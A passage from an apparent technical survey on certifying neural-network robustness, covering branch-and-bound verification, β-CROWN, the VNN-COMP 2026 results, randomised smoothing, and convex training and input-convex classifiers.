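Branch-and-bound keeps a list of undecided cases, which at first contains only the whole perturbation set. It repeats the following steps until the list is empty or it finds an adversarial example:

1. Take a case from the list and compute a lower bound on the margin with a relaxation.
2. If the bound is positive, discard the case as safe.
3. Otherwise, look for a misclassified input in the case, for example by running the network at the relaxed solution.
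4. If there is none in sight, split the case in two and add both halves to the list.

A split can cut the input region or fix the state of an unstable neuron. Splitting on a neuron gives one case with $v\ge0$, where its output is $v$, and another with $v\le0$, where its output is 0. The output is linear in both cases, so neither needs the triangle relaxation. Cutting the input region works well when the network has only a few inputs, but halving the range of every value in a CIFAR-10 image once would create $2^{3072}$ boxes.

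The triangle relaxation fails to certify the earlier classifier with margin $1.2-\max(x_1,x_2)$ on the unit square, although the true minimum is 0.2. The network computes the maximum as $x_2+y$, where $y=\max(0,x_1-x_2)$. If $x_1\ge x_2$, then $y=x_1-x_2$ and the sum is $x_1$; if $x_1\le x_2$, then $y=0$ and the sum is $x_2$. The largest value of the sum is 1 in both cases, so one split on the sign of $x_1-x_2$ gives the exact minimum.

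Splitting $k$ unstable neurons gives at most $2^k$ cases in which every neuron is fixed. Over a box, a linear program that includes the split constraints is exact in each case, so branch-and-bound with such a program is complete.

Splitting also overcomes the convex barrier described in the earlier section. For the network with output $|u_1-1|+|u_2-1|$, even the tightest layer-by-layer relaxation was inexact. With splits on the two hidden neurons, the much weaker triangle relaxation gives the exact minimum using just three cases.

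The split that solved the maximum does not improve IBP's bound. In the case $x_1\ge x_2$, IBP still adds the interval $[0,1]$ for $y$ to the interval $[0,1]$ for $x_2$. Mao and colleagues show that cutting the square into finitely many boxes never makes IBP exact either. Some box always has the form $[p,1]\times[q,1]$ with $q<1$, and on that box IBP bounds $y$ by $1-q$ and the output by $2-q$, which is more than the true maximum of 1.

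Splitting does shrink the excess, however. Cutting the range of $x_2$ into $k$ equal strips gives an upper bound of $1+1/k$, so six strips are enough to certify the classifier above. With fine enough boxes, IBP can decide any case whose true minimum margin is nonzero, even though its bounds never become exact.

### Fast bounds that respect the splits

Fixing a neuron as active or inactive also restricts the inputs. If its pre-activation is $v=x_1-x_2$, the constraint $v\ge0$ cuts the square of allowed inputs along its diagonal, leaving a triangle rather than a box. The backward linear method minimises over the whole perturbation set, so it would ignore this constraint.

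Ignoring the constraint that defines a case can cancel the benefit of the split. The earlier margin $\max(0,x)-\tfrac12x+0.25$ has a minimum of 0.25 for $x$ between $-1$ and 1. In the case $x\ge0$ it equals $\tfrac12x+0.25$. Minimising this expression over the full interval gives $-0.25$ at $x=-1$, which is outside the case.

β-CROWN solves the problem with weak duality. In the case where a neuron has $v\ge0$, it subtracts $\beta v$ from the margin, with $\beta\ge0$. Since $\beta v$ is never negative in this case, any lower bound on the new expression is also a lower bound on the margin. For $v\le0$, it adds $\beta v$ instead. In the example, $\beta=\tfrac12$ cancels the slope and leaves exactly 0.25.

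The backward pass barely changes. If $a_j$ is the coefficient of neuron $j$'s output, the coefficient of its pre-activation becomes

$$g_j=\begin{cases}a_j-\beta_j & \text{in the case } v_j\ge0,\\ \beta_j & \text{in the case } v_j\le0.\end{cases}$$

The α,β-CROWN verifier adjusts these multipliers together with the slopes $\alpha$ of the neurons that are still unstable. Chiu and colleagues use the same framework for their $\ell_2$ relaxation and start each new case from its parent's multipliers, so a few gradient steps per case are enough.

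### How many cases are needed

An activation pattern records which ReLUs are active at an input. Treating each pattern that occurs in the perturbation set as a separate case gives exact bounds with either a one-neuron or a multi-neuron relaxation. Exact bounds therefore never require more final cases than there are patterns. One-neuron relaxations can need a case for every pattern, as they do for a network that computes the maximum of two inputs, which has two patterns. Multi-neuron relaxations never need more cases and sometimes need far fewer.

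Mao and colleagues make the stronger claim that, on every network, one-neuron relaxations need at least as many cases as there are patterns. This cannot be right, because the network $\max(0,x)+\max(0,-x)$ has two patterns on the interval from $-1$ to $1$, yet the triangle relaxation bounds it exactly without a split. They assume in their proof that the triangle relaxation can be exact only when no unstable neuron remains.

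Their main example is the nested maximum of $d$ inputs, which has $2^{d-1}$ patterns. The number of cases that branch-and-bound with a one-neuron relaxation must visit depends on the order of the splits, although they conclude that it must visit all $2^{d-1}$ patterns. Splitting the first comparison, between $x_1$ and $x_2$, leaves a maximum of $d-1$ inputs in both cases, so continuing forwards produces $2^{d-1}$ cases. Splitting the last comparison first leaves one case where the output is $x_d$, which needs no further work, and one with a maximum of $d-1$ inputs, so continuing backwards produces $d$ cases. For ten inputs, the two orders give 512 and 10 cases, while a multi-neuron relaxation needs one.

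A tighter relaxation can reduce the number of cases, but it usually takes longer to solve, so the total time may rise. A verifier that solves 1,000 cases at 0.01 seconds each finishes in 10 seconds, whereas one that solves 10 cases at 5 seconds each takes 50. Fast backward bounds also suit graphics processors, which can work on many cases at once. Mao and colleagues describe a way to cut the input so that the tightest layer-by-layer relaxation is exact on every piece, but finding the pieces can take a lot of computation, and they leave a practical version to future work.

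A loose relaxation can nevertheless certify fewer images overall, even though each case takes less computation. On the attack-trained CIFAR-10 network from an earlier section, Chiu and colleagues gave β-CROWN up to 150 seconds per image, and it certified 12.5% of images at an $\ell_2$ radius of 32/255. Their own tighter relaxation certified 39.5% without any splitting and 49% with it. To limit the computation per case, they computed the most demanding part of the bound once, before the first split, and reused it in every case.

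### The 2026 verification competition

The annual competition VNN-COMP compares verifiers on the same problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes 13 tools, which the organisers ran on cloud machines of equal cost. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, a wrong answer loses 150, and an undecided problem earns nothing. The organisers then rescale the points so that every benchmark (a set of related problems) has equal weight.

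The main track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 problems. α,β-CROWN won with 2,344 points and answered 3,164 problems correctly, 1,982 with proofs and 1,182 with counterexamples. Vibecheck came second with 2,279 points and 3,108 correct answers. Its two developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. PyRAT and NeuralSAT followed with 1,814 and 1,726 points.

α,β-CROWN also won the previous year, ahead of NeuralSAT and PyRAT, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. That edition had seven ranked tools and 16 benchmarks in the main track, so the scores are not comparable.

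The benchmarks range from aircraft control and power grids to malware detection and image recognition. The table shows a selection.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs that vary | Answered by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Power-grid control | 4,000–680,000 | 22–402 | 68 of 69 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet photographs | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 18 of 18 |
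| Residual networks, CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| Residual network, TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 177 of 200 |
| Binarised networks, traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,000 | 36 of 45 |
| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |

Katz and colleagues studied the aircraft networks in 2017. Some of their runs took days, and others never finished. In 2026, three tools answered all 186 questions with a limit of about two minutes per question.

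The results of SuperSimple, a deliberately simple entrant, show how much splitting contributes. It runs a PGD attack, then CROWN and α-CROWN, and stops without splitting if these fail. On the aircraft networks it proved 54 properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 139. SuperSimple ran on a machine without a graphics processor, but this should make little difference to the comparison because the networks are small.

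A tool can give wrong answers even when the theory behind it is correct. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer; α,β-CROWN gave one and NeuralSAT gave 94. Wrong answers include invalid counterexamples as well as false proofs. One tool's 955 penalties came largely from a bug in how it wrote out its counterexamples. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

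### What remains undecided

α,β-CROWN missed 209 problems in the main track. Of these, 77 concern vision transformers, 40 the CIFAR-100 networks, 28 fully connected image classifiers with a short time limit, 23 the TinyImageNet network and 22 networks from certified training. On the traffic-sign benchmark, all 36 answers were counterexamples, and no tool proved a single property.

These proportions do not measure how many ordinary inputs a verifier can handle, because the CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and transformer benchmarks exclude images that CROWN could certify easily. The benchmark from certified training, whose networks were trained with MTL-IBP, gives a better idea because α,β-CROWN was first run on 10,000 test images per network, for up to 1,000 seconds each.

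| Network | Data and $\ell_\infty$ radius | Ordinary accuracy | Certified | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN7 | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| Wide CNN7 | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CNN7 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| Wide CNN7 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| CNN7 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| Wide CNN7 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

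At 2/255, the first network's certified accuracy is about one point higher than that of AD-CERT, the best method in the previous section. The wide network has a lower certified accuracy but could be the more robust of the two, since its figure would rise to 74.61% if every undecided image turned out to be safe. Verification has become a bottleneck here. At 8/255, so few images are undecided that a faster verifier would change little.

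### The largest networks with proofs

VGG-16, with 138 million parameters, is the largest network in the competition, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties. Some of these allow changes to only one pixel, others to the whole image. Size alone is a poor guide to how hard a network is to certify, because a small perturbation set may leave few neurons unstable. The image-generation benchmark contains networks of up to 68 million parameters, some with transformer layers, but only five numbers in the input vary.

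When the whole input image can change, the proofs for transformers cover much smaller models. The two vision transformers in the benchmark have two or three layers, three attention heads and at most 76,000 parameters. They classify about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, and the perturbation radius is only 1/255. Attention multiplies variables together and applies an exponential function, so fixing the state of a few neurons does not make the network linear. Splitting the range of a curved function leaves two shorter curves, which still need a relaxation.

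Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, but this is weak evidence because the benchmark's designers had removed nearly every image with a known adversarial example. They warn that the benchmark may therefore not reveal unsound verifiers. ACT also gave ten wrong answers elsewhere in the competition.

The largest openly released language models have about a trillion parameters, roughly 7,000 times as many as VGG-16 and 13 million times as many as the benchmark's vision transformers. No benchmark in the competition requires a proof about a large language model. The sentence-classification benchmark uses a language model to turn sentences into lists of numbers, but the proofs concern only a small classifier, with 128 hidden neurons, that takes those numbers as input. *ZonoGPT* (2026), from NeuralSAT's developers, begins work on GPT-style models.

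### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing changes the classifier instead of relaxing the network. It runs the network on many copies of the input, each with Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ added, and returns the most common answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved a tight $\ell_2$ guarantee for this smoothed classifier.

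Suppose the network gives class A with probability $p>\tfrac12$ under the noise. Among all classifiers with this probability, the one most vulnerable to a shift $\delta$ is linear, with its boundary perpendicular to $\delta$. If $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, the shift lowers this classifier's probability of class A to

$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\|\delta\|_2/\sigma\big).$$

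This stays above one half as long as $\|\delta\|_2<\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$, so the right-hand side is a certified radius. With $\sigma=0.5$ and $p=0.9$, the radius is 0.64.

The proof treats the network as a black box, so it works for any architecture and size. But $p$ can't be computed exactly for a large network, so the method estimates a lower bound from samples. At a confidence level of 99.9%, a certificate has up to a one in a thousand chance of being wrong. The number of samples also limits the radius. Even if 100,000 noisy copies all get the same answer, the lower bound on $p$ is only 0.99993, which gives a radius of about $3.8\sigma$. The guarantee covers only the smoothed classifier, so an attacker may still fool the original network at the same input.

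In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini and colleagues (2023) removed the noise with a pretrained diffusion model before passing the image to a pretrained classifier. They reached a certified accuracy of 71% on ImageNet at an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.5 without training either model further.

### Networks with a built-in limit

The other route is to limit how fast the network's outputs can change. If the margin has Lipschitz constant $L$, meaning that a change $\delta$ to the input moves it by at most $L\|\delta\|$, then every input with a margin above $L\varepsilon$ is robust at radius $\varepsilon$. For a linear classifier, the smallest such constant is the dual norm of the weights, which gives the exact certificate derived earlier. For a ReLU network and the $\ell_2$ norm, one can bound the network's Lipschitz constant by multiplying the largest stretching factors of the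 weight matrices, since a ReLU never increases distances. Once this bound is computed, certifying an input takes a single pass through the network.

This product is useful only if training or the architecture keeps it small. Chiu and colleagues found that it certified no images on any of the five networks that lacked small Lipschitz constants. On a large CIFAR-10 network trained to have a small constant, it certified 47.5% of 200 images at an $\ell_2$ radius of 8/255, in about a second each. β-CROWN certified only 6%, while the new $\ell_2$ relaxation with branch-and-bound certified 70.5%. The two approaches can therefore be combined, because limiting a network's sensitivity makes it easier to verify, and a relaxation can then certify many of the images that the cruder product misses.

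Other architectures build in the limit for the $\ell_\infty$ norm. One of them, SortNet, outperformed the ReLU networks of the previous section on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation radius of 8/255.

### Comparing certified accuracies

A certified accuracy means little without its norm and radius. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives a perturbation of $\ell_2$ length 1.74, far outside an $\ell_2$ ball of radius 8/255 (about 0.03). A certificate for that ball gives almost no guarantee against the $\ell_\infty$ attack, even though both radii are 8/255.

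The same applies to the smoothing result on ImageNet. A 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 values, so the largest $\ell_\infty$ box that fits inside an $\ell_2$ ball of radius 0.5 has a radius of about 0.33/255, less than one step of an 8-bit colour value. The 71% for smoothing and the 35% for ReLU networks at an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 8/255 also come from different datasets and carry different kinds of guarantee, so their ratio does not show which method is better.

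## Classifiers and training problems made convex by design

The methods in the preceding sections start from a non-convex network and bound its behaviour. Two other lines of work choose the variables or the classifier to make the problem convex. The first rewrites the training of a two-layer network as a convex problem in new weights. The trained network is still a non-convex function of its input, so certifying it on new inputs remains hard. The second uses classifiers whose score is a convex function of the input or of fixed features. These classifiers are easy to certify, but training them is usually non-convex.

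### Convex training of a two-layer network

A ReLU network with one hidden layer of $m$ neurons has the score

$$f(x)=\sum_{j=1}^m \alpha_j\max(0,\,u_j\cdot x).$$

Training usually adds a weight-decay penalty of $\tfrac\beta2\sum_j(\|u_j\|_2^2+\alpha_j^2)$ to the loss. The products of weights $\alpha_ju_j$ and the switching of the ReLUs make the training problem non-convex. Pilanci and Ergen (2020), in *Neural Networks are Convex Regularizers*, found an equivalent convex problem.

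A change of variables removes the products. If $\alpha_j$ is positive, the neuron contributes $\max(0,v\cdot x)$ with $v=\alpha_ju_j$. Doubling $\alpha_j$ and halving $u_j$ leaves $v$ unchanged, but it can change the penalty. For a given $v$, the penalty is lowest when $\|u_j\|_2=\alpha_j$, where it equals $\beta\|v\|_2$. If $\alpha_j$ is negative, the neuron contributes $-\max(0,w\cdot x)$ with $w=|\alpha_j|u_j$, and its lowest penalty is $\beta\|w\|_2$.

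To remove the switching, one lists every way in which a neuron can respond to the training data. A neuron's pattern is the set of training examples that activate it. (The activation patterns of the previous section instead recorded which neurons are active at one input.) Let the rows of $X$ be the training inputs, and let $D_i$ be the diagonal matrix with a 1 for each example in pattern $i$ and a 0 for every other example. A neuron with this pattern has the outputs $D_iXv$, which are linear in $v$. It keeps the pattern as long as $x_k\cdot v\ge0$ for the examples in the pattern and $x_k\cdot v\le0$ for the rest. If the data allow $P$ patterns, the training problem becomes

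$$\min_{v_i,\,w_i}\;\ell\Big(\sum_{i=1}^P D_iX(v_i-w_i),\,y\Big)+\beta\sum_{i=1}^P\big(\|v_i\|_2+\|w_i\|_2\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad (2D_i-I)Xv_i\ge0,\;\;(2D_i-I)Xw_i\ge0.$$

The predictions and constraints are linear in the new variables, so the problem is convex for any convex loss. One $v_i$ and one $w_i$ per pattern are enough, because if two neurons have the same pattern and their output weights have the same sign, their vectors can be added together without changing the predictions on the training data or raising the penalty. The penalty acts on whole vectors as the lasso penalty acts on single weights, so it sets most of the vectors to zero.

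Pilanci and Ergen proved that this problem has the same optimal value as the original if the network has at least $m^*$ neurons, where $m^*$ is the number of non-zero vectors in the convex solution. For $n$ training examples, some solution has at most $n+1$ non-zero vectors. Each non-zero $v_i$ gives a neuron with $u=v_i/\sqrt{\|v_i\|_2}$ and $\alpha=\sqrt{\|v_i\|_2}$, and each non-zero $w_i$ gives a neuron in the same way, but with a negative output weight.

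Suppose the training inputs are the numbers 1 and $-1$ and both targets are 1. A neuron without a bias is active at 1 if its weight is positive and at $-1$ if its weight is negative, so there are two activation patterns. With half the squared error as the loss and $\beta<1$, the solution is $v_1=1-\beta$ and $v_2=-(1-\beta)$. The network then computes $(1-\beta)|x|$, and no network of any width has a lower training objective.

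Gradient descent is not guaranteed to reach the global optimum. Pilanci and Ergen used it to train networks on five one-dimensional examples, starting from ten random points. With 8 neurons it got stuck at local minima, and it reached the optimum more often when they increased the width to 15 and 50.

### The number of patterns

For $n$ examples whose data matrix has rank $r$, the number of patterns satisfies

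$$P\le2\sum_{k=0}^{r-1}\binom{n-1}{k}.$$

The number of patterns is polynomial in $n$ for a fixed rank but exponential in the rank. Five points on a line, with a bias, have rank 2 and allow 10 patterns. For 600 images of 147 values each, the upper bound on the number of patterns exceeds $10^{140}$. Pilanci and Ergen point out that no exact method can avoid this exponential growth unless P = NP. The rank stays small for a convolutional filter that covers only 9 values, but their exact result for such filters applies to a simplified problem in which every image patch has its own label.

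In practice, one draws random vectors $u$, records the pattern each produces, and solves the convex problem with only those patterns. The solution is still a valid network, but its loss is only an upper bound on the optimal loss.

In *Efficient Global Optimization of Two-layer ReLU Networks*, Bai, Gautam and Sojoudi (2022) studied how many patterns are enough. For 600 examples, their theorem requires about 12,000 patterns to ensure, with 90% confidence, that one more random pattern has at most a 10% chance of lowering the loss. The theorem does not limit how far the loss is from the optimum, because a pattern that random sampling rarely finds could still lower the loss a lot. In an experiment with 40 points in the plane, the loss changed little after 128 patterns. They compare this with a theoretical limit of 11,239, but the sum above gives only 80 patterns without a bias and 1,562 with one,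 so the saving is smaller than their comparison suggests.

*Convex Relaxations of ReLU Neural Networks Approximate Global Optima in Polynomial Time* (2024) does bound the distance, under an additional assumption. It shows that a relaxed problem with randomly sampled patterns approximates the optimum to within a logarithmic factor. The number of patterns need only be of order $\ln n$, or $m^*$ if that is larger.

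*A Recovery Guarantee for Sparse Neural Networks* (2025) uses the fact that sparse weights allow far fewer patterns. If every neuron in the example with 600 images may use only two of the 147 values, each pair of values allows at most 1,200 patterns, so there are at most about 13 million in total. *Convex Formulations for Training Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) avoids listing the patterns. It writes the training of a sufficiently wide network as a copositive program, which is convex but intractable, like the completely positive relaxation used in verification. A semidefinite relaxation makes the problem tractable but gives up exactness.

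A network with a lower training loss can be less accurate on test data. Bai and colleagues trained networks to distinguish the digits 2 and 8 in MNIST, using 24 sampled patterns and the squared loss. A general-purpose convex solver reduced the loss to 1.1, but its network labelled only 71.0% of test images correctly. Their own solver, stopped after ten iterations, produced a network with a loss of 223 and a test accuracy of 98.9%, about the same as gradient descent. They attribute the general-purpose solver's low accuracy to overfitting. With cross-entropy instead of the squared loss, that solver reached 98.2%.

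### Adding the attacker

If an attacker changes a training input, a neuron may switch, and the linear formula for its output is then wrong. Bai and colleagues prevent this by requiring each pattern to hold throughout the perturbation set. For $\ell_\infty$ attacks of radius $\varepsilon$, the dual-norm identity turns the requirement into

$$(2D_i-I)Xv_i\ge\varepsilon\|v_i\|_1,\qquad(2D_i-I)Xw_i\ge\varepsilon\|w_i\|_1,$$

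where every entry on the left must be at least the number on the right. Every neuron is then stable over the perturbation set of every training example, so the network is affine on each of these sets. Let $\theta_k$ be the sum of $v_i-w_i$ over the patterns that contain example $k$. With the hinge loss, the worst-case objective is

$$\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^n\max\big(0,\;1-y_k\,\theta_k\cdot x_k+\varepsilon\|\theta_k\|_1\big)+\beta\sum_{i=1}^P\big(\|v_i\|_2+\|w_i\|_2\big).$$

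This is the robust loss of a linear classifier, except that each example has its own weight vector $\theta_k$. The problem is convex, and the inner maximum is exact for every network that satisfies the constraints.

However, the constraints may exclude better networks, so the convex problem gives only an upper bound on the optimum of adversarial training. The gap can be large. In one example, 16 positive points lie one unit apart on the perimeter of the square with corners $(\pm2,\pm2)$, and a negative point lies at the centre. With $\varepsilon=0.6$, the score $|x_1|+|x_2|-1.3$ has zero robust error, because $|x_1|+|x_2|$ is at least 1.4 throughout the positive perturbation sets and at most 1.2 throughout the negative one. A two-layer network can compute this score with four ReLUs and a constant.

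The convex problem cannot yield any robust classifier here. A neuron in the plane switches on or off along a straight line, and the constraints keep this line from cutting any perturbation set. But the positive perturbation sets overlap and form a closed ring, so every line that passes inside the ring cuts at least one of them. Each neuron must therefore be active for all 17 examples or for none. The network is then affine on the data, and it cannot separate the centre from the ring because the centre is the average of the positive examples.

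Bai and colleagues tested the method on 600 small CIFAR-10 images of birds and ships, with 36 sampled patterns. It achieved higher accuracy than adversarial training by gradient descent, both with and without an attack. It also reached a lower training objective, even though it minimises only an upper bound on that objective, so gradient descent had not found the best network. Training on Wong and Kolter's linear relaxation gave an accuracy of 74.05% without an attack and 58.65% under PGD, both lower than with the convex method. The accuracy of a network with ordinary training fell from 79.56% to below 48% under attack.

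The experiments are small, and 36 patterns are far too few for the sampling theorem to apply. The accuracies under attack are also not certified, because the constraints keep neurons stable only around the training examples, and a new image may lie close to a point where a neuron switches.

### An exact robust problem for polynomial activations

Kuelbs, Lall and Pilanci (2024), in *Adversarial Training of Polynomial and ReLU Activation Networks via Convex Optimization*, avoid these constraints by replacing the ReLU with the polynomial $\sigma(t)=0.09t^2+0.5t+0.47$, which approximates it. They give each hidden weight vector $u_j$ length 1 and penalise the sum of the $|\alpha_j|$. The neurons with positive output weights then enter the score only through the matrix

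$$Z=\sum_{\alpha_j>0}\alpha_j\begin{pmatrix}u_j\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}u_j\\1\end{pmatrix}^{\!\top},$$

and a second matrix $Z'$ collects the others. Both are positive semidefinite, and the score is linear in $Z-Z'$. The condition that every $u_j$ has length 1 becomes a linear condition on each matrix. Bartan and Pilanci had shown in 2021 that any two such matrices can be turned back into a network with at most $2(d+1)$ neurons for $d$ inputs, so training without an attacker is an exact semidefinite program.

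With an attacker, the margin after a change $\Delta$ is a quadratic function, $\Delta^\top Q\Delta+g\cdot\Delta+h$, whose coefficients are linear in $Z$ and $Z'$. The margin is at least $s$ throughout the $\ell_2$ ball of radius $\varepsilon$ if and only if some $\lambda\ge0$ satisfies

$$\begin{pmatrix}Q+\lambda I&\tfrac12g\\\tfrac12g^\top&h-s-\lambda\varepsilon^2\end{pmatrix}\succeq0,$$

where $\succeq0$ means that the matrix is positive semidefinite. One direction is weak duality. Multiplying the matrix by $(\Delta,1)$ on both sides shows that the margin is at least $s+\lambda(\varepsilon^2-\|\Delta\|_2^2)$, which is at least $s$ inside the ball. The other direction is a classical theorem called the S-procedure, and it holds even if the quadratic is not convex. For the margin $1-\Delta^2$ and $\varepsilon=\tfrac12$, for example, $\lambda=1$ proves the exact minimum of 0.75.

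The condition is linear in all the unknowns, so the robust training problem is a semidefinite program. Kuelbs and colleagues proved that this program has the same optimum as adversarial training of a sufficiently wide network. This is consistent with the earlier section's hardness result for robust learning with degree-2 polynomials, because that result concerns perturbations in a box, and minimising a quadratic over a ball is much easier.

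On a breast cancer dataset, robust and ordinary training both gave 99.3% accuracy without an attack. Under $\ell_\infty$ attacks of size 0.9, the robust network scored 76.4% and the ordinary one 15.0%. On radar data, robust training lowered accuracy from 83.1% to 80.3% without an attack but raised it from 52.1% to 64.8% under attacks of size 0.25. Kuelbs and colleagues generated these attacks with the fast gradient sign method, which can miss the worst input for a quadratic classifier.

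### Retraining the last two layers of a deep network

Kuelbs and colleagues also replaced the last two layers of a ResNet-18, a standard deep image classifier, and kept the weights from ordinary training in the other layers. The table gives test accuracies on CIFAR-10 under $\ell_\infty$ attacks. The share of the data is the share used to retrain the last two layers, except in the last two rows, where it is the share used for the whole training.

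| Training | Share of data | No attack | 2/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last two layers, robust ReLU | 100% | 92.0% | 67.6% | 40.1% |
| Last two layers, robust ReLU | 1% | 93.5% | 38.9% | 16.8% |
| Last two layers, robust polynomial | 1% | 93.4% | 55.8% | 30.8% |
| Whole network, sharpness-aware | 100% | 92.8% | 52.0% | 16.9% |
| Whole network, ordinary | 100% | 94.0% | 38.6% | 17.0% |

When data was scarce, the polynomial version did much better than the ReLU version. Kuelbs and colleagues suggest that the polynomial version is protected from overfitting because it can represent a smaller range of functions.

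The experiment does not show that convex training makes a deep network robust. The retrained layers resist changes to the features they receive, but the earlier layers may turn a small change in the pixels into a large change in those features. The comparison also omits standard adversarial training on PGD attacks. The table's baseline is sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for weights whose loss changes little when the weights, rather than the inputs, change. The attack was probably weak, since the ordinary network kept 17.0% accuracy at 8/255, and strong attacks usually leave an undefended network with almost none. At this size, Kuelbs and colleagues also replaced the exact solver with Adam, a common gradient method, and turned the ReLU constraints into penalties.

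### Scores that are convex in the input

The second approach simplifies certification rather than training. *Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks* (Pfrommer, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) considers tasks where only one class needs protection. In spam filtering, for example, senders alter spam to get it past the filter, but nobody alters a legitimate message to make it look like spam. The paper's classifier predicts the protected class when a convex score $f(x)$ is positive.

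A convex function lies above each of its tangents, so for any change $\delta$,

$$f(x+\delta)\;\ge\;f(x)+\nabla f(x)\cdot\delta\;\ge\;f(x)-\|\nabla f(x)\|_*\|\delta\|.$$

If $f$ is convex and $f(x)>0$, no change to $x$ smaller than $f(x)/\|\nabla f(x)\|_*$ can change the sign of $f$. At a kink, any subgradient can replace the gradient. This certificate holds for every norm, with $\|\cdot\|_*$ denoting its dual, and takes one forward and one backward pass through the network.

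For a linear score, the bound is exact. For $f(x)=x^2-1$ at $x=2$, it gives a radius of $3/4$, while the true distance to the boundary is 1. The score $|x|-1$ defines the same classifier and gives a radius of 1, so the tightness depends on which convex function represents the classifier. A verifier could get an exact answer by minimising $f$ over the perturbation set. This is a convex problem, but solving it takes longer than computing the bound.

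The argument fails for inputs classified as negative. To flip the answer, the attacker has to raise $f$, and a tangent gives no upper bound on a convex function. For example, $f(x)=x^2-1$ has value $-1$ and zero gradient at $x=0$, yet moving to any point beyond 1 changes the answer. Finding the worst change requires maximising a convex function, which is hard in general.

An input-convex network is a ReLU network whose weights after the first layer are non-negative. Each neuron is convex in the input because non-negative sums of convex functions are convex and the ReLU is convex and non-decreasing. Direct connections from the input to later layers may have weights of either sign. *Dual Certified White-Box Inference for Input Convex Neural Networks* (2026) studies versions with added quadratic and norm terms. It certifies inference results rather than robustness, but the tangent argument also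 applies to these networks if the perturbation changes only variables in which they are convex.

Pfrommer and colleagues' certificates were strongest for $\ell_1$ attacks. On images of malware files, where each pixel is one byte, their radii were about a hundred times those of randomised smoothing. A radius of $r$ covers arbitrary changes to $r$ bytes, but reordering a program's instructions can change many more. For the $\ell_2$ norm, the radii were generally slightly smaller than those of Gaussian smoothing. Certifying a CIFAR-10 image took 0.002 seconds, compared with about 6 seconds for smoothing and 9 for α,β-CROWN.

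The method can cover several classes if one of them is protected. The protected class has a convex score and every other class has a concave one, so each margin is convex. If all the scores were convex, the margins would be differences of convex functions, which need not be convex, and the certificate would not apply.

### Which labels a convex score can fit

For a convex score $f$, the inputs with $f(x)\le0$ form a convex set. Such a score therefore cannot fit four points at 0, 1, 2 and 3 on a line with alternating labels. If the points at 1 and 3 are negative, the negative region must also contain the positive point at 2. Protecting the other class instead does not help, because a convex set that contains 0 and 2 also contains 1.

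The four points of the XOR problem are easier, although no linear classifier can separate them. Let $(0,1)$ and $(1,0)$ be positive and $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$ negative. The score $|x_1-x_2|-\tfrac12$ is convex and fits all four labels. At $(1,0)$ it equals $\tfrac12$ and its gradient is $(1,-1)$, so the certified $\ell_\infty$ radius is $\tfrac14$, which is exact. The score $|x_1+x_2-1|-\tfrac12$ gives the same certified radius at $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$.

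To fit more labellings, Pfrommer and colleagues apply the convex function to fixed features $\phi(x)$ instead of the input. They use $\phi(x)=(x-\mu,\,|x-\mu|)$, where $\mu$ is the average input. This divides the certified radius by the Lipschitz constant of $\phi$, which is at most 1 for $\ell_\infty$, $\sqrt2$ for $\ell_2$ and 2 for $\ell_1$. With $\mu=1.5$, the four points on the line become the corners of a trapezium with equal labels at opposite corners. A convex score can then separate the two classes, as it can in the XOR problem.

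### Fitting cats and dogs

A convex classifier may be able to fit image training data in high dimensions, even though convexity seems too restrictive for images. Pfrommer and colleagues tried to rebuild each cat image in the CIFAR-10 training set as a weighted average of all 5,000 dog images, and each dog image from the cat images. Every attempt left a clear error, so no cat image lies in the convex hull of the dog images. They proved that this is enough for an input-convex ReLU network to label all 10,000 images correctly.

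Training did not find a network that fits the training images perfectly. Without the feature map, accuracy was 73.4% on the training images and 57.3% on the test images when cats were the protected class, and 77.2% and 63.9% when dogs were. Pfrommer and colleagues pose achieving a perfect fit as an open problem. Since a perfect fit exists, the low training accuracy must come from the size of the network or from the optimisation.

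Solving that problem would not by itself produce a good classifier. Pfrommer and colleagues also proved that random points with arbitrary labels are almost surely separable if there are at least as many dimensions as points, even though such labels have no pattern to learn. This theorem does not explain why the CIFAR-10 images of cats and dogs are separable, because there are 10,000 of them and each has only 3,072 dimensions.

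A convex classifier can fit its training data perfectly and still generalise poorly. One example labels an image a dog, the negative class, only if it lies in the convex hull of the training dogs, and its score is the distance from that hull. The score is convex, and the classifier makes no errors on the training set. But earlier studies that Pfrommer and colleagues cite found that no CIFAR-10 test image is a weighted average of training images, so no test dog lies in the hull. The classifier therefore labels every test dog a cat, and its test accuracy is 50%.
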